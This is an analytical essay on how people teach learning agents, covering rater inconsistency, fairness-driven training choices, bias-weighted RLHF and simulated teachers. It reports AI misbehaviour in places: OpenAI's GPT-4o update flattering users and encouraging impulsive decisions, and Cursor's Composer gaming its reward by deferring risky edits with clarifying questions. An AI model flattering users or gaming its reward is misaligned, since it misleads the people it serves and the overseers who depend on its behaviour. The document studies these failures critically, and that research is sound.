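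There is good evidence that people learned the formula, weaker evidence that they could apply it elsewhere, and inconclusive evidence on whether the robot benefited in the new task. The new task also closely resembled the original, with the same penalty for movement and distance measured from a line. The p-values for the reward errors, as low as 10⁻¹³, are too small to come from ten people's totals, so the test presumably treated each reward as a separate observation.

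The researchers also trained ten people to specify the correct movements directly, and a robot copied those movements. Copying was more accurate for movements of up to about 2.8 seconds towards the point and 0.7 seconds towards the line. Over longer periods, the robots that learned from rewards did better. For a short movement, a designer can therefore skip teaching people about rewards and ask them to show the robot what to do.

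### When training the teacher pays

Suppose training a teacher takes 30 minutes and shortens each later lesson from ten minutes to six. By the eighth lesson, the training has saved more time than it took. Someone who teaches a household robot twice a week would reach that point within a month. She can also learn from the robot's mistakes, so her training can happen gradually as she uses it.

A passer-by who gives one lesson would lose 26 minutes, so it makes more sense for the robot to ask her questions. With the 100 objects, seven yes-or-no questions take about half a minute, less time than it would take to explain why objects near the dividing point are useful. If the robot needs a demonstration, the interface can choose the starting point.

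For a paid rater who makes 1,000 judgements at 30 seconds each, the same training takes as much time as 60 judgements. It is worthwhile if it makes each judgement more than about 6% more useful. But a mistake in the training material affects everyone who takes the course, so averaging their answers won't remove the resulting error. The employer should test trained raters on new cases with known answers instead of asking whether they understood, because most of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants reported no problems with instructions that they had not followed correctly.

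Training also teaches people to give feedback suited to a particular kind of learner. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training in a preference model does this too. Suppose a developer replaces the robot arm's algorithm with one like TAMER, which chooses the action with the best predicted immediate feedback. The formula that Sun and colleagues taught always gives the highest immediate reward to the smallest movement, so the better the teacher has learned it, the more reliably the arm will stay where it is.

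## Raters and users as teachers of language models

A person paid to compare a chatbot's answers may never see how her choices affect it, whereas a dog's owner can see whether the dog keeps to the path after being praised. The rater picks the better of two answers, then moves on to the next pair. A developer may train a model on her choice weeks later, along with thousands of other people's choices, and she may never use that model.

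Raters lack much of what helped the teachers in the dog experiments. Chuang and colleagues' participants responded to what the dog had just done, and the same feedback taught the dog nothing when its order was shuffled. A rater can't repeat a lesson that failed, praise less as the model improves, or notice that her preference for long answers is teaching the model to ramble. A user who presses thumbs-up under a recipe may only mean "thank you", and may not know that she is teaching the model.

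Having many teachers helps with accidental mistakes. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if all five are drawn to the longer answer, the majority will be too. So a designer with thousands of teachers has to worry most about the errors they share.

### People who know they are training an AI

Raters may know that an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied the effect of this knowledge with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In five experiments, the researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to make proposals. These participants gave up money to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not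 they stood to benefit.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments in which people accepted or rejected proposals for splitting $10, some of them knowing that their responses would train an AI. Each participant responded to 24 proposals, half from an AI and half from another person, with offers between $1 and $6. In the first experiment, 110 people expected to meet the AI they were training in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people who knew nothing about any training. The second experiment added a group whose AI would meet only other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no difference between this group and the people who expected to meet their own AI. Direct self-interest therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, though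 some people may have hoped that others would do the same for them.

Participants gave up little money by rejecting unfair offers. The researchers paid them 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all offers of $3 or less lost about 5 cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if rejecting them cost more.

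Participants in the 2024 study who had trained an AI kept up their changed behaviour when the researchers invited them back and told them that their answers would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but it could also reflect a wish to be consistent with earlier choices. In WashU's account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that the researchers didn't ask about motives and that people may have been "taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. If the behaviour did become a habit, raters who change projects may bring the first project's standards with them.

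Whether this behaviour spoils the data depends on what the designer wants to learn. Suppose an AI proposer splits $10 and keeps whatever it doesn't offer, and that people normally accept $2 in 80% of cases and $4 in 95%. It earns an average of $6.40 by offering $2 and $5.70 by offering $4, so it will offer $2. If people who know they are training it accept $2 only 60% of the time, that offer earns an average of $4.80, and the AI will offer $4. The participants get the fair AI they wanted, but a designer who uses the same data to predict how people treat low offers in everyday life will overestimate how often people reject them. These participants resemble pedagogic demonstrators, who also change what they do in order to inform a learner.

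Knox and colleagues found no such difference between Tetris trainers who knew the agent was learning and those who didn't. Those trainers were judging the agent's play, so they could give honest feedback without sacrificing anything. In the ultimatum game, the person's own choices are the training data, and teaching the system conflicts with earning money. The ultimatum game result is therefore most relevant to systems that learn from what users do, such as what they buy, click on or type, and less relevant to raters who only judge.

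### Whether the change is deliberate

A participant might reject low offers because they have worked out that doing so will produce a fairer AI, or just because they feel that someone training an AI ought to. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the game so that calculation and fairness would favor different choices. Participants trained an AI that would respond to offers instead of making them. In a later session, either they or other people would make offers to it.

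Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers when training this AI, even though accepting would have benefited those who expected to play against it later. A participant who accepts $2 gets the money now and teaches the AI to accept $2 from her later, when she can keep the other $8. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

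The result is good evidence that people weren't maximising their own earnings, but weaker evidence that they weren't thinking, because someone could decide after careful thought that an AI shouldn't accept unfair treatment, even from her. Measuring how long people take to choose, or asking them to predict what the AI will learn, would help distinguish a quick reaction from a principle. Either way, a designer can't assume that people have planned how their choices will affect the learner. It is safer to ask explicitly "What should the AI do here?" or "What would you do here?"

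### Answers without an opinion behind them

The participants in these games seem to have cared about fairness, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. They recommend that developers check for one before deciding how to combine people's answers. Their argument draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question asked months apart.

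One paper sorts ratings into four categories. Its examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. In each example, one person gave the same reply different scores.

| Category | What the person was rating | Scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion but answers anyway | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
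| Constructed preference: the person forms an opinion on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task or the person's attention failed | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, in this case not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | Train on it |

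To place a rating in a category, they propose four checks:

- Show the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
- Reword the item without changing its meaning. Large changes suggest a constructed preference.
- Swap the order of the two answers. A changed choice suggests that the rater is taking a short cut.
- Compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that she has no clear position on it.

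For the simplest version, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 50 cents per rating, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

The researchers had no new ratings designed for these checks, so they looked for near-repeats in existing data. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges scored by the same person, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The chatbot's reply was identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so some of the score differences may have come from differences in the replies. In 44 pairs, the prompt, reply and model were all the same. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference.

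The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. Three pairs of requests asked for roughly the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Another pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, is less clearly equivalent. One version includes the phrase "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", so a careful rater could find the second more worrying.

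### What inconsistency can and cannot show

A person who changes her answer may still have a preference. Someone with a weak preference might choose answer A 75% of the time. If her choices are independent, she will give the same answer twice in 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of repeats. Someone choosing at random will do so in 50% of repeats. Over 20 repeats, the first person will average 12 or 13 matching answers and the second 10, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a 75% choice can be a real weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable.

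Raters can also give the same answer repeatedly without having a preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one by a reward difference of 2, so with β = 1 they choose it 88% of the time. The other 40% have no opinion. If they choose at random, the short answer wins 73% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a difference of about 1, which is too small but still favours the short answer. If they instead always pick the long answer to save effort, the short answer wins only 53%, and the learned difference falls to about 0.1.

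The repeat test would rank these raters in the wrong order. Those who always pick the longer answer are perfectly consistent, while those with a real preference repeat their choice only 79% of the time. A developer who filtered by consistency would keep the choices based on length and discard some of the real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the designer meant something else.

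Their classification doesn't rely on inconsistency alone. They also judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and assumed that nobody could have one about a greeting. They classified all 18 inconsistencies involving generic content as non-attitudes and present this as support for their categories. But generic content was already one of the features they used to identify non-attitudes, so their method partly guarantees this result. A person might also score a greeting lower the third time because she has grown tired of it, which would be a real reaction. COACH is designed to use this kind of feedback, in which teachers compare a learner with its past behaviour.

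### The harm verdicts that flipped

The paper's most striking result is that leaving out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This calculation used a different measure of inconsistency, which didn't involve repeating or rewording anything. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected from random sets of her scores

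A ratio near 1 means her scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign of weak or missing preferences.

A high ratio could equally be a sign of careful judgement. Suppose a rater's scores usually have a variance of 900. If she gives five prompts about animals 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, the variance of those scores is 12.5, and its ratio to her usual variance is about 0.01. If she gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, the variance is 1,000 and the ratio is 1.1. But if the prompts range from a question about sedating a dog for surgery to a request for ways to torture one, the second set of scores is more sensible, and she might give exactly the same scores a month later.

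The same problem affects the finding that inconsistent raters are more lenient. Raters who were more consistent than average gave scores 13.2 points higher than the rest, and the researchers infer that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. But raters who distinguish between mild and serious requests would also give lower average scores than raters who condemn everything on a sensitive theme. The 13 points are the gap between the two groups, although the abstract describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If the groups are about equal in size, removing one shifts the overall average by only about half as much.

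The paper also doesn't explain how the 18.6% was calculated. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be about 11%, while the two counts added together would be close to 19%.

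The analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues shows that the choice of raters can change which requests a model learns to treat as harmful, especially when only five people judge each request. It doesn't show that the excluded people had no preferences, or that excluding them would improve a model. They leave open the effect on reward models.

Designers need several kinds of evidence to tell whether a rater lacks a preference. They should let raters answer "can't judge", because a forced choice produces answers even from people who have no opinion. They should also show raters some items twice, including some with an obvious right answer. If a rater is consistent on those but changes her mind about a political reply, inattention is an unlikely explanation. Designers can also test whether her ratings predict what she does, such as which of two assistants she chooses to keep using.

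### Giving suspect judgements less weight

Filtering removes a rater's good judgements along with her bad ones. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead keep every judgement and give each its own value of β, the parameter for how reliably people choose the better option. A language model first estimates D, the probability that a judgement reflects a cognitive bias, such as continuing a failing project because of the money already spent on it. Then

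β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the chance of bias at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a judgement with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model learns to score the biased answer 1.1 higher, because that difference predicts a three-to-one split. If the language model assigns an 80% chance of bias to each of the three judgements and 20% to the other, the reward model learns to score the correct answer about 2.6 higher. It now treats choices like the three flagged ones as almost random, so they have very little effect on the scores.

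The estimate D depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose. A rater who avoids the trap in a misleading question therefore keeps her full influence. A method that discounted every answer to such questions would also discount some of the most useful judgements.

The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions from two datasets for measuring cognitive biases. They paired each correct answer with a biased one and constructed the preference labels themselves instead of collecting judgements from raters. They usually marked the biased answer as preferred in three out of four pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly on the larger dataset, CogBias. Without this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

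| Biased labels for each correct label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The column for fixed β shows how reinforcement learning can exaggerate a shared error. In the middle row, a quarter of the labels were correct, but a model trained to maximize reward almost never gave the correct answer. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better, because they reduce the influence of good and bad labels equally. On the smaller dataset, adjusting β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9–10% for the fixed values. That test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance.

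The method works only where the judging model recognises the bias. The share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed β for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but at most one point higher for the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%. After the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each kind to correct the judging model's systematic mistakes, it identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time across all the biases.

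It is unclear what the simulated raters contributed. If the judging model can usually tell which answer is biased, a developer could train on its choices and ignore the labels. The main experiments compare the method with fixed and random values of β, but not with this simpler alternative. The constructed labels also make the problem unusually clear-cut, because every pair contains one correct answer and one textbook error. Real raters disagree about whether a reply to a grieving person is kind or evasive, and there is no agreed correct answer. A judging model could then mistake an unfamiliar value for a bias and override the people who hold it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method for biases that psychologists have long studied.

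### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A developer may not check for a bias that its users share. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

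According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

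Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be a useful signal, and they become harmful only when they have enough weight to override the signal that penalises flattery. Suppose the main reward model gives an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while a model of users' ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the first score plus w times the second. With w = 1, the honest answer wins by 2.5 to 1.9. With w = 3, the flattering answer wins by 3.7 to 3.5. The ratings data are the same in both cases, and they may still be good at identifying broken or irrelevant answers.

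A thumbs-up also comes too early to show whether advice was good. A user who is told that her plan to leave her job is brilliant may give a thumbs-up at once and regret leaving a month later. In the terms used for comparing clips, she has judged the answer's immediate return, not its later consequences.

OpenAI's checks before release had similar limits. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial users could not provide an independent check, because users will tend to give good ratings to a model trained to please them.

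### Learning from live conversations

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they do rephrase a question, correct a mistake, say thank you or give up. Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi studied such responses in two large collections of real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025). They tested whether a model learns more from what the user said was wrong than from knowing only that the user was dissatisfied. The details of the complaint helped with short, carefully written test questions but not with longer and more complex ones. A complaint is hard to learn from when the original request was unclear, because a better answer may not exist.

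Companies get clearer signals when users have to act on the output. Cursor makes a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit, and she accepts or ignores the suggestion. In September 2025, the company described how it trains its suggestion model on these decisions. In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion is worth

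0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The measured benefit was that the model interrupted them less often with suggestions they didn't want.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Cursor, March 2026) describes applying the same approach to Composer, the company's agent for longer programming tasks. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, trains on them and can release a new version several times a day. Users therefore soon respond to what the last round of training changed, which restores some of the contact between teacher and learner that ordinary rating removes. In a comparison with live users, the agent's edits stayed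 in the code about 2% more often, and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied messages. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself, on behaviour close to what it was training for.

Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback without doing better work. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and nobody could reject code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing much less often and changed the reward.

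## Testing a teachable agent with people

Cursor could correct Composer while people were using it, but the designer of a robot for hospital patients has to find faults before any patient teaches it. Testing in stages makes finding them cheaper and safer.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with a few people | Whether people understand the task and the controls, and how they respond | Which algorithm is better |
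| Simulated teacher, many runs | Whether the algorithm can learn at all, and which kinds of mistake upset it | Whether people make those mistakes |
| Small study with real teachers | Large differences between algorithms, and unexpected ways of teaching | Small differences and lasting effects |
| Intended users over weeks or months | Whether people keep teaching and end up with a useful learner | Exactly what caused a change, because much else changes too |

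### The pilot

Hilpert and colleagues tried their instructions, questions and videos on four people before the main study. A pilot this small can reveal confusing instructions and provide rough numbers for a simulated teacher, such as how long people take to respond and how often they contradict themselves.

Suppose someone picks the worse of two clips 10% of the time, and her mistakes are independent. If she judges each pair twice, her answers will differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of pairs. A designer who sees 18% disagreement can use 10% as a first estimate of her error rate, though repeating pairs won't reveal a mistake that she makes every time.

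### Building a simulated teacher

Comparing six algorithms on two tasks, with ten one-hour runs per algorithm on each task, would take 120 hours of a teacher's time. For similar reasons, *CueLearner* (2025) used programs as teachers in all but its final experiment, which tested navigation with real human feedback.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, designed a set of simulated teachers for comparing clips. The simplest is the *oracle*, which adds up the true rewards in each clip and always chooses the higher total. Each of the others changes one thing:

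| Teacher | How it differs from the oracle |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

For a clip of H steps, the short-sighted teacher calculates

total = Σ γ^(H−t) × r_t

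where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the first step counts only 0.6% as much as the last. Other researchers use the label differently. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), a "myopic" teacher gives less weight to the end of the clip, and one that gives it more weight is "amnesic".

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with the oracle, a teacher that makes no mistakes, but often did badly with noisy or mistaken teachers. With a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped pairs or called ties were more useful than the oracle. Researchers still use these teachers. *PB²* (2025), for example, has a version of the tie-calling teacher that answers at random when two totals are close.

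All six teachers judge a clip by the rewards within it, so none chooses by regret, which fitted people's choices better in the delivery game. Metz and colleagues also generated feedback from an expert's estimates of future reward, which helps when a short clip may contain no reward. The mistaken teacher's errors are independent of one another, unlike a preference for long answers that thousands of raters share.

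The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* never respond late, because the program waits for each comparison. A simulated teacher that gives praise and blame needs a delay. A designer could have it judge each step, reverse 10% of its judgements, withhold half of them and deliver the rest 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. If the robot acts ten times a second, that feedback arrives two to eight steps after the action.

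A teacher who takes over the controls also needs a rule for when to do so. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. These people tended to step in after the robot had stopped making progress, whereas earlier simulations often had the teacher step in when the robot's latest action was poor. The researchers therefore made their simulated teacher more likely to take over when the estimated value of the robot's position had risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps.

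Their simulated teacher also makes imperfect corrections, because people did. After the average human correction, the estimated time to finish was 3.16 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in demonstrations. These estimates come from a program that had learned its own way of doing each task, so they may be too high when a person used a different grasp that also works.

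Some simulated teachers should be programmed to act maliciously, so that designers can safely find out how much hostile feedback it takes to teach a robot something dangerous. Baraka and colleagues recommend taking malicious users seriously and cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was producing hateful messages within 16 hours.

### Language models in the teacher's role

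Language models can simulate teachers who explain things in words. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a study of competitive programming, OpenAI's o1-mini advised another model in two roles: a student relying on its own knowledge, and a teacher who could also consult the study's dataset. The teacher's feedback was more specific and helped more than the student's. But the roles differed in access to reference material, which is only part of what distinguishes a good human teacher from a student.

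Simulated people can also be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models as users of a customer-service agent. The simulated users were more cooperative, more alike in style and less often frustrated or unclear. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with real people, and received more favourable ratings from them.

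Results also depend on which language model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by nearly nine percentage points between users simulated by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and those simulated by Sonnet 4.5.

The people in these two studies were customers rather than teachers, and newer models may imitate people better. Still, a learner that asks too many questions could do very well in tests with a simulated teacher that keeps answering when a person would stop. A designer should try several language models as the teacher, give some of them a reason to stop early, and compare their replies with those from the pilot.

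### When people replace the simulation

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether simulated teachers rank algorithms as people do. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The researchers then repeated the comparison with three simulated teachers. One responded to lack of progress, another responded to poor actions, and the third took over at random about as often as the people had.

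The ranking of the established methods depended on the teacher. The HIL-SERL method did better with random interventions and worse with the teacher that responded to poor actions. HG-DAgger, which copies the operator, had the advantage with that second teacher. Only the progress-based teacher produced the same ranking of all six algorithms as human teachers did.

This is good evidence that the choice of simulated teacher can change which algorithm looks best. The evidence for the progress-based teacher is weaker. The same researchers had fitted it to people's interventions, and with only four people, two algorithms with similar scores could easily swap ranks. Three of the six algorithms were also closely related: the researchers' new method, a version of it without one component, and the method it extends.

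The ranking of methods found with human teachers may not hold elsewhere either. With people teaching, HG-DAgger learned something in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available, while HIL-SERL failed to learn. In the original HIL-SERL experiments, which used other tasks and longer training, HG-DAgger did much worse than HIL-SERL.

Even the progress-based teacher was poor at predicting individual interventions. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of the moments it picked were correct. Random guessing scored 8.4% on both measures. Ranking algorithms, predicting people's actions and inferring their goals are different tasks, so a model needs a separate test for each.

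Replacing simulated teachers with people doesn't always change which method performs best. The method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) kept its advantage when people supplied the ratings, even though they often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar true rewards. The same paper cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor, who found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than the researchers.

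People may also disagree with the score used as the truth in a simulation. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward shown above each. For some pairs, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect, which an oracle would never do. A test that counts such choices as errors would penalise a learner for doing what people want.

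### What to measure

Baraka and colleagues urge researchers to treat people "as humans, not oracles" and to do more with less data, computation and human effort. A test should therefore record what the teaching demanded of the person as well as how well the learner performed. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of attempts before teaching, and a designer compares two methods:

| | Corrections | Demonstrations |
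|---|---|---|
| Teacher's time, including watching | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Success with the teacher ready to help | 95% | 75% |
| Success after the teacher leaves | 80% | 60% |
| Unaided improvement per minute of teaching | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 35 | 60 |
| Teacher's correct predictions of what the robot will do | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Demonstrations produce more improvement per minute of teaching, while corrections do better on every other measure except total time. A user with 20 minutes to spare might reasonably choose demonstrations, while a factory that will run the robot for years should choose corrections. Improvement per minute can mislead on its own because early lessons usually help most, so a very short session will look efficient. A graph of the agent's unaided performance against teaching time is more informative.

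Researchers often measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people chose between robot paths that three methods had selected. The researchers measured how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones and how demanding people found the choices. The median workload score was 1.83 with the new method, compared with 2.33 and 2.67 for the other two.

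Which feedback method performs better can depend on how researchers measure effort. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a rater compare two groups of clips at once and turns each answer into several pairwise preferences. In simulations where a program selected the groups, this method produced 1,209 preferences on average, compared with 400 from ordinary pairs. Average performance was 41% higher, though that difference could be due to chance. When the researchers allowed both methods the same number of preferences, the group method did significantly worse.

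Neither count measures the rater's time, and watching two groups of up to eight clips takes longer than watching two clips. In a separate evaluation, experts produced 86.7% more preferences with an interactive version, in which they chose the groups themselves. The paper's main performance claim, a 69% improvement for this version, comes from simulation. The simulated rater chose groups by their true rewards, which a person can only estimate by looking.

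### How many teachers are enough

Suppose a designer wants to know which of two interfaces helps people teach better. Robots taught through one succeed in 60% of attempts on average, and those taught through the other in 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between teachers. The difference is half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call medium. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test, the designer needs about

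n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

people in each group. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to 64. With 45-minute sessions, the 128 people would need 96 hours.

Many studies of robot teaching are much smaller. Sun and colleagues compared groups of ten when they trained people to give rewards, as did Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues when they taught people a preference model. A study with ten people per group has only about an 18% chance of detecting a medium difference (0.5 standard deviations). The observed difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant, so a study that detects a medium difference will estimate it at nearly twice its true size or more. Groups of ten can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

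A study needs fewer people if each person tries both interfaces. If the difference between each person's two results has the same standard deviation as the results themselves, 34 people are enough. *CRED*, in which 25 people each used all three methods, would have about a 67% chance of detecting a medium difference between two of them. But people may teach better the second time whichever interface they use, so the designer has to vary the order.

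Collecting more answers from each person helps less than it seems to. If ten people each judge 50 pairs, and personal habits account for 10% of the variation, the 500 answers give about as much information as 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or 85, independent answers. Repeating a simulation with new random numbers doesn't replace testing with people, because it measures how much the algorithm varies rather than how much teachers do.

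### Intended users, over time

Even a large sample may not represent the people who will teach the agent. Hilpert and colleagues recruited online workers who had completed at least 100 paid tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more. These workers are used to following written instructions. The participants in *CRED* came from a university campus and were aged 20 to 39. Neither group can show how well an 80-year-old with poor hearing would teach an exercise robot, one of the uses Baraka and colleagues describe.

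The tasks are usually simple too. *Q-OIL* narrowed the range of starting positions to save time when people supervised its robots. The robots were simulated, so a dropped can did no damage. At home, a person may interrupt much sooner when the robot is holding their own dishes, and may have to teach while cooking or while someone else gives the robot different instructions.

Novelty can make results look better in a short study than they would in ordinary use. Baraka and colleagues call for long-term evaluations because both teachers and robots learn. If results improve over a month, the designer can test whether the teacher has improved by giving them an untrained robot and checking whether it learns faster than the first one did.

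A long study must also count the people who stop teaching. Suppose 30 households receive a robot. After two months, 12 are still teaching it, and their robots succeed 90% of the time. The other 18 gave up when their robots had reached 40%. The average across all 30 is 60%, but a report on active users alone would give 90% and omit the main problem, which is that most households quit.

### Teachers who have adapted to the robot

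Hilpert and colleagues objected to live studies because people compensate for the robot's faults. If a robot doesn't respond to gentle corrections, for example, its teacher will start to exaggerate them, and a researcher may mistake the exaggeration for the teacher's preferred style.

This matters most when a designer is deciding which controls to offer, because people can't show that they want to explain something if the robot accepts only praise. In a test of a finished system, the teachers should already be accustomed to its faults, because teachers who are new to it would show only what happens in the first few lessons.

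Adaptation becomes a problem again when the robot changes. A teacher who has learned to exaggerate corrections may overcorrect a new version that needs only small ones. Before an update, the designer can test the new version with both experienced teachers and beginners. If the experienced teachers do worse than the beginners, they are probably still compensating for the old version's faults, and the update should come with a warning and time to practise.
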